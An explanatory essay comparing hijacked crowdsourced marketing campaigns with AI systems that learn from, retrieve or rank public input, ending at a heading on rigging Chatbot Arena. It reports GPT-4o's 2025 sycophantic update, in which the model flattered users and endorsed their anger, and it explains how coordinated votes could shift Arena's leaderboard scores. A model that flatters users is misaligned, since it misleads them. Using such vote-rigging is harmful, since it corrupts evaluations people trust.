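# What hijacked crowdsourced marketing campaigns teach about AI systems that take public input

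## Public invitations, and the ways a system can use what people send in

Since the mid-2000s, companies and public bodies have invited the public to name products, choose between designs, post under a hashtag or talk to a chatbot. The general practice is called crowdsourcing. Dahl and Hofstetter (2021), in *Crowdsourcing*, trace the word to the editors of *Wired* magazine, who used it in 2005 to describe organisations that hand tasks to internet users. The host is the company or body that issues the invitation and whose name goes on the result. A contributor is anyone who sends in an entry, vote, post, rating, edit or message to a chatbot. User-generated content is material that members of the public make, rather than the host.

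A hijack occurs when several contributors use a host's invitation to produce a public result that the host did not intend and would reject. Marketing has almost two decades of examples. AI developers now take in public contributions as well. Hundreds of millions of people type into chatbots, and the companies that run them use much of what people type.

### Why firms ask, and what they give up

The most formal kind of invitation is the ideation contest, in which a firm asks the public for ideas, names or designs. It announces a problem and the rules, collects entries, judges them by expert panel or public vote, and rewards the winners.

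Frito-Lay's Do Us a Flavor contest, which came to the United States in 2012, asked the public to propose a potato chip flavour with a catchy title and up to three ingredients. A panel chose three, Frito-Lay put them in shops, and the public voted. The winner received a million dollars or one per cent of the flavour's net sales for the year, whichever was greater. The company got publicity among younger buyers, whom it had been losing, and a faster route to market. *Frito-Lay's Do Us a Flavor Contest*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, estimates that the process took about ten months from first entries to final vote, compared with 16 to 22 months for an ordinary new product. The company also got data from the contest, which its marketing chief called "a new way of getting consumer research" (Clifford, 2012, *Social media give a view of buyers*). But reviewers harshly criticised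 some of the finalists, and the 2013 winner seems to have disappeared from sale, so the contest may have been worth more as advertising than as product development.

Other firms, including Dell, Lego, Starbucks and Threadless, have obtained valuable product ideas from contests, according to the Rotterdam School of Management, and ideas from the crowd can be better than those of professional designers. Buyers seem to agree, since telling them that a product came from the crowd raised its sales by up to 20 per cent in field experiments that Dahl and Hofstetter summarise.

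Investors are more cautious, according to a study of stock prices around 508 contest announcements by Zixia Cao, Hui Feng and Michael Wiles, summarised by the American Marketing Association (2023). On average, an announcement raised the firm's stock price by 0.18 per cent, but it also raised the firm's idiosyncratic risk, the risk that does not come from the wider market, by 0.15 per cent. Investors could not tell what the crowd would come up with. Contests aimed at professionals brought higher returns and lower risk than contests open to everyone, but letting the crowd vote also increased returns. A host therefore has a financial reason to hand over the decision, even though that is the part of the process it most needs to control.

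Gatzweiler, Blazevic and Piller studied that loss of control in *Dark Side or Bright Light*. They examined 37 ideation contests and found 66 pieces of deviant content across 25 of them. Deviant content means contributions that break a contest's norms or expectations, whether or not they break its written rules. Five professionals from agencies and contest platforms told them that extreme, destructive entries make up about one per cent of submissions, and that entries within the rules but plainly unwanted make up about five per cent. These are rough figures from a handful of interviews. The professionals also agreed that a single bad incident can damage an entire contest, as happened when offensive suggestions took over a vote to name a Mountain Dew drink.

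Entries that obey the rules are in some ways harder to handle, because the host has no clear grounds for removing them. In 2011 the German manufacturer Henkel asked the public to design a label for its Pril dishwashing liquid. One man submitted a drawing of a grilled chicken with a slogan about the liquid's delicious chicken taste, and asked his Twitter followers to vote for it. He told Gatzweiler and colleagues that the design had nothing to do with Pril but complied with the terms. It reached the top of the vote, but Henkel disqualified it and promoted a more conventional design. The national press covered the story.

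### Five uses of a contribution

Once a contribution has arrived, a system can do five things with it. Many systems do more than one.

A system can publish what people send in. Ideation contests usually display every entry on a public site, where other entrants can read it and comment. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) recounts that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, for a time posted users' shared chats on the open web, where search engines could index them, and withdrew the feature after a public backlash.

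A system can count contributions toward a ranking. The brewer Samuel Adams asked social media users to vote on the yeast, hops and colour of a beer. On the website Arena, anonymous visitors chat with AI models, compare them and vote, and the votes shape a public leaderboard. A good deal now depends on those votes. Every major AI laboratory uses the leaderboard, and Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, put the annualised revenue of the company's paid evaluation service at 100 million dollars.

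A system can reply to people on the host's behalf. The shopping site Gilt Groupe set up Facebook chats in which its engineers talked with customers, and Google's Gemini writes a reply, under Google's name, to whatever a user types. A Gilt engineer could recognize a provocation and ignore it, but a chatbot normally replies before anyone at the company has seen the message or the answer.

A system can learn from what people send in. Frito-Lay counted clicks on an "I'd Eat That" button and found that a beer-battered onion-ring flavour was popular in California and Ohio. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, which makes programming software, turns users' reactions to its coding model Composer into training signals and can release an improved version as often as every five hours.

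Finally, a system can leave the contribution where it is and look it up later as a source. Wal-Mart studied tweets that were not written for it when deciding whether to stock lollipop-shaped cake makers. BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta put on a public website in 2022, could search the internet during a conversation and base its reply on the pages it found. People whose contributions are used this way need not know that the host exists.

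A language model uses separate mechanisms to learn from clicks and to look up posts, and their effects last for different lengths of time. In a marketing department, the two are much the same activity, since in both cases an employee reads something and decides what to do.

### How a language model learns, and how it looks things up

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, writes by predicting the next token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark), adding it to the text and predicting again. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions.

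OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of the unfinished sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned". The model guesses the next word, at first almost at random. The training software compares the guess with the word that actually followed and shifts the weights slightly to make that word more probable. This first stage, called pre-training, runs over trillions of words and can occupy a supercomputer for months, according to OpenAI. The company says the finished model keeps no copies of the texts, only weights that reflect patterns in them. But it also mentions removing duplicate texts to reduce the risk that a model will repeat its training data, so those weights may still allow a model to reproduce some of the texts.

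The training texts include public web pages, forums and blogs, so someone who posts on a public forum may contribute to a model without having accepted any invitation. Chats are another source. King and colleagues read the privacy policies of six American developers as they stood in May 2025 and concluded that all six appeared to train on users' chats by default. Later that year Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) introduced a setting that lets users of its Claude chatbot decide whether their chats are used for training. Developers do not use everything they collect. OpenAI, for example, filters out hate speech, adult content and spam, among other things, before training.

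A pre-trained model can continue text but is a poor assistant. In post-training, developers first show it examples of good answers and then use reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, the training software scores them, and the weights shift to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The scores combine several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The last of these, preference feedback, consists of ratings, such as a thumbs up or thumbs down, that push the model towards the answers people favoured.

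The weight given to user approval can change which answers training favours. In a simplified example with invented numbers, a blunt answer scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If accuracy counts for 80 per cent of the total, the blunt answer scores higher overall, 0.80 to 0.66. If the two signals count equally, the same user ratings put the flattering answer ahead, 0.75 to 0.65, and training will favour flattery.

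Something like this happened to OpenAI in April 2025. An update to GPT-4o added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a further reward signal, along with other changes. Nobody had organised the ratings, but the updated model was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged their anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to the changes together weakening the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI restored the earlier version within days.

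In retrieval, the system fetches documents when someone asks a question and writes its answer from them, without changing the model's weights. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes the steps. The model first decides whether the latest message calls for a search. If it does, the model writes a query, an ordinary search engine returns documents, and the model draws a relevant passage from them. The passage is added to the conversation, and the model uses it to write its reply. A retrieved page is one of a few the model works from, rather than one of a vast number as in training, and an edit to it can change the next answer.

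An output filter is a separate check on what the model has written, and it can block or replace a reply before the user sees it. It can be anything from a list of forbidden words to a second model trained to recognise harmful text. The filter doesn't change the model, so the model may produce the same reply next time and the filter will have to catch it again. Filtering training data, by contrast, removes material before the model learns from it. An output filter may also depend on public contributions. Anthropic uses people's chats, with their permission, to make its systems for detecting harmful content more accurate.

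### What outlasts the conversation

Chatbots adapt quickly to what a user tells them, but they usually don't learn from it permanently. According to MIT News, a model's weights stay fixed after release, and although the model can pick up a new task from a few examples in a conversation, it loses that knowledge before the next one begins. A user who talks a chatbot into saying something foolish has, so far, affected one conversation. Publishing a screenshot may cause lasting embarrassment, but it doesn't change the model.

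Many AI products now keep notes on their users. Hornstein's *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* reports that ChatGPT remembers details about its users and that Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code records their preferences and feedback. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes Claude's notes as stored in a separate database that the model consults when needed. Such notes still have an effect after the conversation ends, but normally only for the user they concern. A page that a system retrieves can affect anyone whose question brings it up, as long as the page stays unchanged and the system keeps using it.

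Changes to the weights reach every user of that version of the model, and they are the hardest to undo. Someone can delete a harmful document that a system retrieves. But according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern that training has written into the weights. The developer can instead go back to an earlier version, as OpenAI did, or train again.

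These lasting changes usually come after a delay. A developer stores a rating or chat, which may later help shape a new model. Anthropic keeps feedback for up to five years, and keeps chats for the same period if the user permits training on them. The delay gives a developer time to inspect what people have sent in. Shuster and colleagues, who cite the hostile users of Microsoft's chatbot Tay, planned to train BlenderBot 3 on its conversations in successive large batches rather than update it live. Cursor has cut the interval to about five hours, though Jackson and colleagues still test each new version before releasing it.

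A contest host who dislikes an entry can refuse it, overrule the vote or take down the site. An AI developer may be dealing with a leaderboard, a chatbot's reply, a retrieved page or a model that has already finished training. Together, the two histories raise the question of which failures seen in marketing campaigns recur in such AI systems, and which remedies still work.

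## What counts as a hijack

A hijack has four parts. A host issues an invitation, several contributors respond, the result appears in the host's own channel (its contest site, hashtag or chatbot), and the host would reject that result. If any part is missing, the host may still have a problem, but a different one that usually calls for a different response.

Public criticism counts as a hijack only if the company invited input; otherwise it is ordinary criticism. In March 2010 the environmental group Greenpeace released a video accusing Nestlé of helping to destroy Indonesian rainforest by using palm oil in KitKat bars. Neumann (2013), a bachelor's thesis on five social media crises, reports that the video drew 1.6 million views and that thousands of hostile comments followed on Nestlé's pages. Nestlé had not asked for opinions on palm oil. Its Facebook pages allowed comments, but if that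 counted as an invitation, every angry thread would be a hijack.

A hijack takes more than one contributor. One person acting alone produces only an offensive entry, which the host can usually delete under its own terms. In the contest to name a Mountain Dew drink, voters turned such an entry into a hijack. Gatzweiler and colleagues describe how someone suggested a slogan defending Hitler, which collected more than 11,250 votes in 24 hours and rose to the top of the ranking, where every visitor could see it. Other people then flooded the site with offensive names.

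One person with enough fake accounts could have produced the same ranking, though, and that would be fraud. Someone who fakes votes to win a prize typically wants what the contest offers and depends on the host not noticing. The host may be unable to tell fraud from a hijack by the vote total alone, and a host that dislikes the leading entry has a motive to call it fraud.

Coordination alone does not make a hijack either. In November 2011 the German website Netzpiloten asked its readers to choose the worst social media blunder of the year. The poultry producer Wiesenhof won with 81 per cent of the vote, ahead of the drugstore chain Schlecker with seven, according to W&V's *Größter Social Media Fehltritt 2011 Oops!Award geht an Wiesenhof*. The organisers attributed the margin to the animal rights group PETA, which had drawn attention to the vote on Facebook, but they accepted the result and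 gave Wiesenhof the award.

A joke is not a hijack if it remains one entry among many or if the host is happy to go along with it. The definition does not depend on motive, so people who are furious, bored or amused can all take part in the same hijack.

### Deviant entries are common, and some are useful

Hosts deal with deviant content much more often than with hijacks. Gatzweiler and colleagues found such content in about two-thirds of the contests they examined, but none of the entries from those contests that they discuss in most detail came close to taking over a contest.

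The researchers began by entering three contests themselves and searching blogs and the press for incidents. They also interviewed professionals from agencies and contest platforms, eight people who had posted deviant content, and six managers from companies that had hosted contests. Some contributors had not realised that their entries were out of place, while others had set out to criticise or provoke the host with entries that obeyed the rules.

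The professionals said that deviant entries are rare when an agency draws on its own curated community and more common when anyone can enter. A manager in the car industry said that his company had treated some deviant entries as noise and filtered them out with low scores, but had stopped others that it saw as threats.

For the main part of the study, the researchers collected 66 contests through Google and an online directory, of which only 37 were still accessible. They used the three winning entries in each contest as a picture of what the host had wanted and compared all the other entries with them. The three authors and a specialist in consumer sociology discussed each doubtful case, and three contest managers reviewed the resulting categories.

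This method has two weaknesses. Hosts embarrassed by a contest have more reason to take its site down, so the 37 contests that remained online may be milder than those that disappeared. Judging entries against the winners also makes deviance depend partly on the host's taste. One entry in a Volkswagen contest for in-car apps was a virtual "worst possible front seat passenger", who could take the form of a mother or husband and comment on the driving. The researchers classed it as deviant, although the winning app did something very similar with a neutral smiley face.

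Gatzweiler and colleagues sort deviant content into four overlapping patterns. Some content violates the terms and conditions, such as pornography, stolen designs or malicious software. Other content questions the contest, the platform or the host, as when people use the comment fields to accuse a company of exploiting their ideas. A third kind departs from general norms, and a fourth merely differs from the entries that the host rewarded.

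In one example of complaints about a host, Kraft Foods Australia asked the public to name a cheese snack based on the spread Vegemite. It received nearly 50,000 suggestions and chose "iSnack 2.0" without giving the participants a say in the decision. They ridiculed the name on Twitter and international blogs until Kraft dropped it. This was a backlash rather than a hijack, because Kraft had picked the name.

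Gatzweiler and colleagues found five themes among the deviant entries that a contest's own terms allow.

| Theme | Contest | Deviant entry |
|---|---|---|
| Humour | Siemens and Osram: LED lighting for well-being | Dental braces with built-in lights, illustrated by a goat wearing braces |
| Provocation | Bavarian government: ideas for the state | A minimum set of criteria for parents who want to raise children |
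| Uniqueness | Volkswagen: apps for cars | The "worst possible front seat passenger" |
| Breach of technical norms | Bombardier: transport in growing cities | A "Bedcar" that carries sleeping people to the office in their own beds |
| Breach of social norms | Volkswagen: apps for cars | A collection of cocktail recipes |

Some of these entries helped their hosts. Other participants found the illuminated braces hilarious, then began suggesting improvements. One proposed using the lights as tooth jewels, and another wanted to add ultraviolet light to kill bacteria in the mouth, which the researchers regard as a promising idea for dental care at home. A filter that removed everything unusual would have removed the braces too. The Bavarian entry started a heated discussion about incompetent parents and alternative forms of childcare. The evidence for these benefits is limited to comments and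 follow-up ideas, and there is no sign that a host turned any of them into a product.

In the Bombardier contest, the researchers counted only four deviant ideas among 204, or about two per cent. A host could read all four and decide what to do about each, but would have more difficulty once other people started supporting one of them.

### A winning label that broke no rule

Henkel's Pril contest of 2011 drew more than 50,000 label designs. The company planned to sell the winning labels as a limited edition and at first said that a public vote would choose them. A grilled-chicken label led for a long time. Its designer, a Hamburg advertising copywriter named Peter Breuer, told Gatzweiler and colleagues that it was "evil and innocent at the same time" and that he had greatly underestimated how far his appeal for votes would travel. Other popular entries included a monster shouting the product's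 name and a label reading "Your mother washes up with Pril".

According to Neumann, whose account relies on press reports, Henkel changed the rules during the contest so that a jury would choose two winners from the ten most popular designs. It also began checking new entries before publishing them. When people protested on Pril's Facebook and Twitter pages, Henkel deleted some of their comments, and the protests grew.

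Sources disagree about how the chicken left the contest. Gatzweiler and colleagues write that Henkel disqualified it. Neumann writes that Breuer withdrew it himself because the contest had become too unnerving. Neumann's account is secondhand but gives a reason. Gatzweiler and colleagues had spoken to Breuer but mention the disqualification only in passing. These two accounts aren't enough to settle the matter, but they agree that the public's favourite did not win and that Henkel had stepped in to influence the outcome.

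Henkel then deleted votes, saying that some participants had used technical means to distort the vote. A label promising a fresh pretzel scent fell from the top ten to 56th place. It had almost 2,000 recommendations on Facebook but only 1,680 remaining votes in the contest. The gap doesn't prove that Henkel cheated, since people can recommend a design without voting for it, but many users took it as proof. Henkel had already changed the rules once to get a result it preferred, and it was now asking the public to trust its count.

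The two winning designs came from the bottom of the top ten, hundreds of votes behind the leaders. A Henkel spokeswoman denied that the company had intended to keep only designs that suited the brand. Henkel later tried to calm people down with a Facebook raffle of 111 bottles with the monster label, and another 777 were sold on eBay.

Pril meets all four parts of the definition. Henkel had invited designs and votes, many people voted for a joke, the joke led the ranking on Henkel's own site, and Henkel did not want to sell it. Breuer's entry complied with the terms, so a hijack does not require anyone to break a rule. If Henkel was right about the technical manipulation, the vote total included both fraudulent votes and real votes for the joke. The monster bottles show that a host can change its mind about what it rejects, so it makes sense to judge a hijack by what the host wanted when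 the result appeared, before it began to repair the damage.

Neumann blames most of the crisis on Henkel's response, especially the deleted comments and votes, and thinks more open communication could have prevented it. That may be optimistic, because Henkel had promised to let the public decide but no longer wanted to, and a friendlier explanation would not have changed that.

### Protest through an official invitation

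On 22 April 2014 the New York City Police Department asked people to post photographs of themselves with its officers under the hashtag #myNYPD. A few did, with pictures taken at a Yankees game or in Central Park, according to Northeastern University's *What makes a hashtag like #metoo or #myNYPD go viral?* Then other users began posting photographs and accounts of police violence under the same hashtag. People posted more than 100,000 tweets with the hashtag in three days.

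*Hijacking #myNYPD* (Jackson and Foucault Welles, 2015) is the main study of the episode. It analyses 13,631 of the tweets, a random tenth of the total, and maps who mentioned or retweeted whom. In the largest connected part of this network, 7,338 users clustered around a small number of accounts. The most prominent account belonged to Occupy Wall Street, the protest movement against economic inequality. It had 660 links from other users, more than twice as many as the next account. Most of the others in the top 12 belonged to activist groups, alternative news organisations and individual citizens.

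The police department was in the top 12 too, mostly because people were quoting its request to attack it. Jackson found nobody who defended the police among the 100 most retweeted accounts. This measures what circulated rather than everything people posted, and the friendly photographs from the ballpark barely registered. Circulation is the measure that matters for a hashtag campaign because most people see the posts that spread.

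Popular posts relied on satire or outrage. One user paired a photograph of an officer kneeling on a man's chest and neck with the cheerful remark that the police could help with a stiff neck. Groups such as CopWatch, which teaches people what rights they have when monitoring the police, posted pictures of injured and dead people and listed the names of people killed by officers. Occupy Wall Street used both satire and outrage, and Jackson suggests that this is why its messages reached so many different groups.

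This counts as a hijack even though anyone can use a hashtag and the police did not own this one, because they had created and publicised it, and it contained their name. People who looked up the campaign where the department had told them to look found the photographs of violence. In this sense a hashtag is as much a host's channel as a contest page, although the host has far less control over it. Henkel could delete votes and hold back labels, but the police department had no jury and no ranking it could adjust.

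The protest also had no single organiser. Jackson describes it as nearly spontaneous but strategic, with retweets linking otherwise unconnected messages into one story. A coordinated group in this setting can consist largely of people who see what others are doing and join in.

### Mischief aimed at marketing

In 2017 the British crisp maker Walkers invited people to post selfies for an automatically generated video, and some sent photographs of notorious criminals instead. It is harder to explain why people would target a crisp brand than a police department, since police violence is an obvious reason for anger.

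Truong, Jesudoss and Molesworth (2022), in *Consumer mischief as playful resistance to marketing in Twitter hashtag hijacking*, argue that the contributors were playing. They borrow the sociologist Roger Caillois's distinction between ludus, play that follows rules, and paidia, play that is spontaneous and unruly. A company that runs a competition offers ludus, with a task, a hashtag and a prize. Contributors who know what the company wants can make up a different game, which aims to spoil the first. This briefly gives them power over people who are normally more powerful than they are.

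Many of the tweets fit this account. One user enjoyed the Walkers failure and wrote "love it when marketing backfires". Another posted a clip of Steve Carell looking awkward in the television comedy *The Office*, captioned as if he were on the Walkers marketing team and had just realised what was happening. The users seem to have had no complaint about Walkers or its crisps. Truong and colleagues conclude that users were targeting marketing, which they resented as an intrusion into their online space, and that the harm to the brand was incidental.

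The study shows that playful hijacking exists and describes it well, but it can't show how much of the response was playful, because its tweets were selected for playfulness. It looked at 12 brand campaigns, set aside the successful ones and gathered 1,542 tweets about those that had gone wrong. It then kept the 323 tweets that showed playfulness, 159 of them about Walkers, and left out any that were merely angry. Of the 323, 84 expressed enjoyment at the failure of a company's marketing, 83 ridiculed marketers or their profession, and 15 kept the joke going after Walkers had apologised.

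Their other main example, from the Australian airline Qantas, is less convincing. In 2011 Qantas asked people to describe their dream luxury inflight experience under the hashtag #QantasLuxury, with first-class pyjamas and toiletries as prizes. Its negotiations with its unions had recently failed, and the press had covered the dispute widely. Replies arrived at 51 tweets a minute, and most made fun of the campaign and the company. One user subtitled a scene from the film *Downfall* so that Hitler, as the airline's chief executive, berated his staff over the hashtag. This mocks the marketing department, but it also mocks the chief executive. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that Qantas, unlike Walkers, was already unpopular. The same campaign, and sometimes the same post, can include both play and protest.

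### Who wants to be seen

Both protesters and jokers want an audience. The people who posted under #myNYPD wanted others to see the photographs, and Jackson describes newspapers and television stations picking up the story within a day or two. Someone who sends Walkers a picture of a murderer wants it to appear in the finished video and wants other users to share it. Neither has much reason to hide the result, so the host usually finds out quickly. Someone who rigs a vote to win a prize, by contrast, is better off if nobody finds out.

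The difference matters for AI systems because many of them take in contributions privately. Only the developer sees a thumbs-down on a chatbot's answer, so it is a poor way to protest publicly. A joker might still try it if there were a good chance that the chatbot would repeat the joke in public. The lack of an audience helps someone who wants to change a system's answers without being noticed. Marketing hijacks are therefore probably a better guide to AI systems that publish or reply at once than to those that learn slowly and in private.

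Motive also affects what would satisfy contributors. Protesters may stop if the host deals with their complaint, or at least answers it. Some of the Walkers jokers kept going after an apology because it gave them new material.

### What the host is owed

Some people regard hijacking as an abuse of an invitation, as New York's two tabloids did with #myNYPD. Jackson found that the *Post* and the *Daily News* called the participants "trolls" and "cop-haters", and that a *Daily News* editorial credited the police with saving thousands of lives. A more general objection is that hijacking harms the other contributors. Gatzweiler and colleagues warn that deviant entries can make a contest look frivolous and discourage people from taking part. Most people who designed a Pril label probably didn't intend to embarrass Henkel, and a vote dominated by jokes gave them less chance of seeing their work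 in a shop.

Others see a hijack as a fair answer to the host's question. Ari Melber of MSNBC said of the police campaign, "If you ask people for their stories, you better be prepared to listen." Jackson agrees, and sees the episode as a way for people whom the press usually ignores to be heard. They got little room even in the coverage of the hijack. Only three of the six national television networks in her sample reported the story, and most outlets treated it as a public relations mistake and quoted only the police commissioner and other police representatives. Jackson plainly sympathizes with the protesters, but her evidence on who was quoted supports the view that they had few other ways to reach the same audience.

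Neither view works for every case, because hosts promise different things. The police department asked for photographs and promised nothing in return. It is also a public body, and people who believe its officers have mistreated them have a right to say so, including under the campaign's hashtag. Walkers was a private company running a prize competition. It had the right to refuse pictures of murderers, and nobody would have lost anything important if it did.

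Henkel is in a weaker position, because it said the vote would decide, then changed the rules when it saw who was winning. A host is entitled to have contributors follow its rules, but not to get the result it hoped for. A host that wants the final say can reserve it at the start.

A company has to explain clearly how it will choose a winner. Techdirt's *User-Generated Ad Contest Leads To User-Generated Backlash* reports that entrants accused the rum brand Malibu of rigging a 2007 contest for home-made video advertisements, which had a prize of 25,000 dollars or a banana grove. According to the rules, which one entrant quoted in a comment below the article, the YouTube vote counted for a quarter of the final score, and the rest depended on relevance to the brand, originality and a celebrity judge. He thought the contest was fair but the rules were so badly worded that people had expected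 the vote to decide the winner. Others complained that the company had announced a winner while voting was still open. Nobody had hijacked the contest, but Malibu, like Henkel, had contributors who believed it had asked for their votes and then ignored them.

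## Votes and rankings decided by a coordinated few

In an open vote with many entries, a small group can often outvote the rest of the public. Hosts usually assume that the public is too large for this to happen.

Suppose 10,000 people vote honestly on 200 suggested names, and the most popular name gets 400 votes, or four per cent. The average name gets 50. A group that agrees on a different name needs only 401 votes to win, less than four per cent of the new total. Most of the other voters may detest the group's choice, but they have spread their votes over 200 names and have no easy way to unite behind one of them.

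If there are only two names and the honest votes split 6,000 to 4,000, a group that wants the trailing name to win has to add 2,001 votes, about five times as many as in the naming contest.

Attracting more honest voters helps less than a host might expect. With 20,000 honest votes spread over the 200 names in the same way, the group needs 801, still under four per cent of all votes cast. Hosts often rely on dilution, assuming that many honest contributions will make a few hostile ones harmless. Dilution works better when honest votes are concentrated on a few entries, but a naming contest encourages people to spread them out. If the host also displays a running total, the group can see how many more votes it needs.

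### Many people, many accounts or a program

A group can get its 401 votes by persuading 401 people, and the host then has no false votes to remove, even if the winner is a joke. In 2009 NASA asked the public to name a room on the International Space Station. It offered its own list of names and screened the public's suggestions for offensive ones, according to *Crowdsourcing Fails (Durex, Mountain Dew, and NASA)*, a Harvard student's post. The television host Stephen Colbert told his viewers to vote for "Colbert", which received more than 230,000 votes, about 40,000 more than Serenity, the most popular of NASA's own suggestions. NASA gave his name to a treadmill instead. In 2016 the British public similarly chose Boaty McBoatface as the name for a research ship.

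One person can also vote 401 times, by opening many accounts or by making the votes seem to come from different computers. Requiring people to log in helps only if accounts are hard to get, and if a cheat spreads the votes over several days, the entry may look genuinely popular.

The third method is to write a program that votes automatically. It's the fastest, but also the easiest to stop, because the host can set a test that people pass and programs fail. The same test doesn't stop Colbert's viewers, and it only slows down a person with many accounts. Real campaigns often mix these methods, which makes it hard to tell afterwards what happened.

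### Dub the Dew

In August 2012 a website called Dub the Dew invited people to suggest and vote on names for a green-apple version of Mountain Dew. Many people assumed that PepsiCo, which owns the brand, was running the vote. Consumerist's *Mountain Dew Debacle Shows Why You Can't Let The Internet Play* (2012) criticised Mountain Dew for the idea, then added a statement from the brand that one of its customers had created the campaign for a local market. The Harvard post identifies this customer as Villa Fresh Italian Kitchen, a restaurant company. Gatzweiler and colleagues also name Villa as the host, but they wrongly describe Mountain Dew as Villa's brand.

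Visitors typed their suggestions into an open text box, and nobody seems to have checked them first. Techdirt's *Famous Prankster 'The Internet' Hijacks Another Promotional Campaign* contrasts this with an earlier PepsiCo vote on a new flavour, where people could only choose one of three buttons. Besides the slogan defending Hitler, the leading entries included "Diabeetus", "Gushing Granny" and "Sierra Mist", the name of another soft drink. The most popular serious suggestion appears to have been "Tempest". TIME's *Mountain Dew’s ‘Dub the Dew’ Online Poll Goes Horribly Wrong* reports that pranksters also broke into the site and added an antisemitic banner about the 11 September attacks. The organisers shut the promotion down.

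It isn't clear which pranksters produced the votes, or how. Most suspicion fell on 4chan, an anonymous message board known for pranks. Its users blamed the discussion site Reddit, and Reddit users blamed 4chan. The slogan collected 11,250 votes in a day, which could have come from people voting by hand or from a program. 4chan had 5.6 million visitors a month in 2009, so about two in every thousand of them could have produced that total by voting once each. A program as fast as one that a prankster used on a TIME magazine poll that year could have done it in a little over two minutes.

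Mountain Dew had to apologise for a vote it had not run. It admitted on Twitter that the campaign had "definitely lost to The Internet" and said it was helping its customer clean up. Few people outside the restaurant business would have connected the offensive names with Villa, because the site carried Mountain Dew's name.

### The TIME 100 poll

Much more is known about the TIME poll, which the magazine ran on its own website. It asked people to rate the influence of public figures on a scale up to 100, and ranked the figures by their average rating. The winner was "moot", the online name of Christopher Poole, the 21-year-old founder of 4chan, with 16,794,368 votes and an average rating of 90, according to TIME (2009). The Malaysian politician Anwar Ibrahim came second with an average of 47. The boxer Manny Pacquiao received more votes than moot, over 20 million, but had a lower average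 rating.

A group can push an average up or down. If 1,000 people have given a candidate an average rating of 50, another 250 ratings of 100 raise the average to 60, while 250 ratings of 1 lower it to about 40. Poole's supporters rated him high and his rivals low. They also arranged the ranking so that the first letters of the top 21 names spelled "marblecake, also the game", an in-joke. Devoted fans might have put Poole first without cheating, but they are very unlikely to have put the next 20 people in that order by accident.

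Most of what is known about the methods comes from two posts on the blog Music Machinery, based on conversations with participants, who were proud of what they had done and may have exaggerated. According to *Inside the precision hack* (2009), about a dozen people did most of the work and roughly a thousand others ran voting programs for them. An unknown number of internet users also cast votes without realising it. TIME at first had almost no checks on who was voting. It later deleted millions of votes for Poole and apparently restored an earlier state of the poll, but the group soon got around the new checks.

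One program cast ten million votes, about 3.3 per cent of the poll's total, and disguised them so that they seemed to come from many computers. Several people may have been running copies of it. Another participant could cast about 5,000 votes a minute on his own.

About two weeks before the poll ended, TIME added reCAPTCHA, a test that required voters to type distorted words from an image. The voting programs stopped working at once, and the message in the ranking soon became gibberish. Music Machinery's *moot wins, Time Inc. loses* (2009) describes how the group then voted by hand. They calculated that they needed 191,209 votes to restore the message. Some members spent more than 40 hours voting, and at its fastest the group cast about 200 votes a minute. They finished the day after TIME officially closed the poll, while the site was still accepting votes.

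Luis von Ahn, who led the reCAPTCHA project, said the group cast tens of millions of votes before TIME added the test and only about 200,000 afterwards. He argued that the hijack would never have happened if TIME had used the test from the beginning. He had a product to defend, but his figures show how much the test slowed the group down. The earlier votes had already made most of the changes the group wanted, and the test couldn't stop a dozen determined people from making the comparatively small ones that remained.

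TIME's public response was relaxed. A spokesperson said that the magazine had taken "many preventative measures" and that Poole had "a passionate community of users", according to MediaPost's *Time's '100 Most Influential' Gets Hacked* (2009). When TIME announced the result, it said that its technical team had stopped several attempts to hack the vote, but it didn't mention the message. Its online managing editor said that "doubting the results is kind of the point" of an internet poll. Three years later, in an article on Dub the Dew, the magazine acknowledged that 4chan had put its founder first and manipulated the next 20 places.

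The blog post *Time's hacked poll* defended the magazine, arguing that nobody could fully secure such a poll against a large and determined group. Its author and his friends had used programs and recruited readers to reach the top of another TIME poll in 1999. TIME could treat the episode as entertainment because very little depended on the result.

### How Arena turns votes into scores

Much more depends on the Arena leaderboard, formerly known as Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. A visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for one answer, declares a tie or abstains. Visitors can't write in an offensive name, and they aren't supposed to know which models they are comparing. But Arena combines all these comparisons into one ranking, so a vote can affect models that the voter never saw.

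It does this with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that gives each competitor a score for its strength. If models A and B have scores a and b, the probability that a voter prefers A is:

P(A beats B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

Equal scores give each model a 50 per cent chance, and A's chance rises as its lead grows. A computer finds the set of scores that best fits all the recorded votes. Arena then converts the scores to the scale of the Elo system, best known from chess, on which the same formula becomes:

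P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

If A has 1,200 points and B has 1,100, the formula gives A a 64 per cent chance of winning. In the simplest version of Elo, which Chatbot Arena used at first, each vote moves a model's score by a fixed step multiplied by the difference between the actual and expected result. With a step of 4, if A wins, it gains 4 × (1 − 0.64), or 1.44 points, and B loses the same amount. If B wins, it takes 2.56 points from A, because that result was less expected.

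If a third model, C, has 1,099 points, a vote for A over B that lowers B to 1,098.56 moves C ahead of B, even though C wasn't part of the comparison. Someone who wants to promote C therefore has a reason to vote against B whenever it appears. Bradley-Terry has the same weakness because it calculates all the scores together, so a vote on one pair can shift the rest.

The effect of extra votes also depends on how many have already been cast. If two models have split 1,000 votes equally, 50 extra votes for one of them put it about 17 points ahead on the Elo scale. If they have split 10,000 votes equally, the same 50 votes produce a lead of less than two points, and a group would need 500 extra votes to produce a 17-point lead.

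### Rigging Chatbot Arena in simulation

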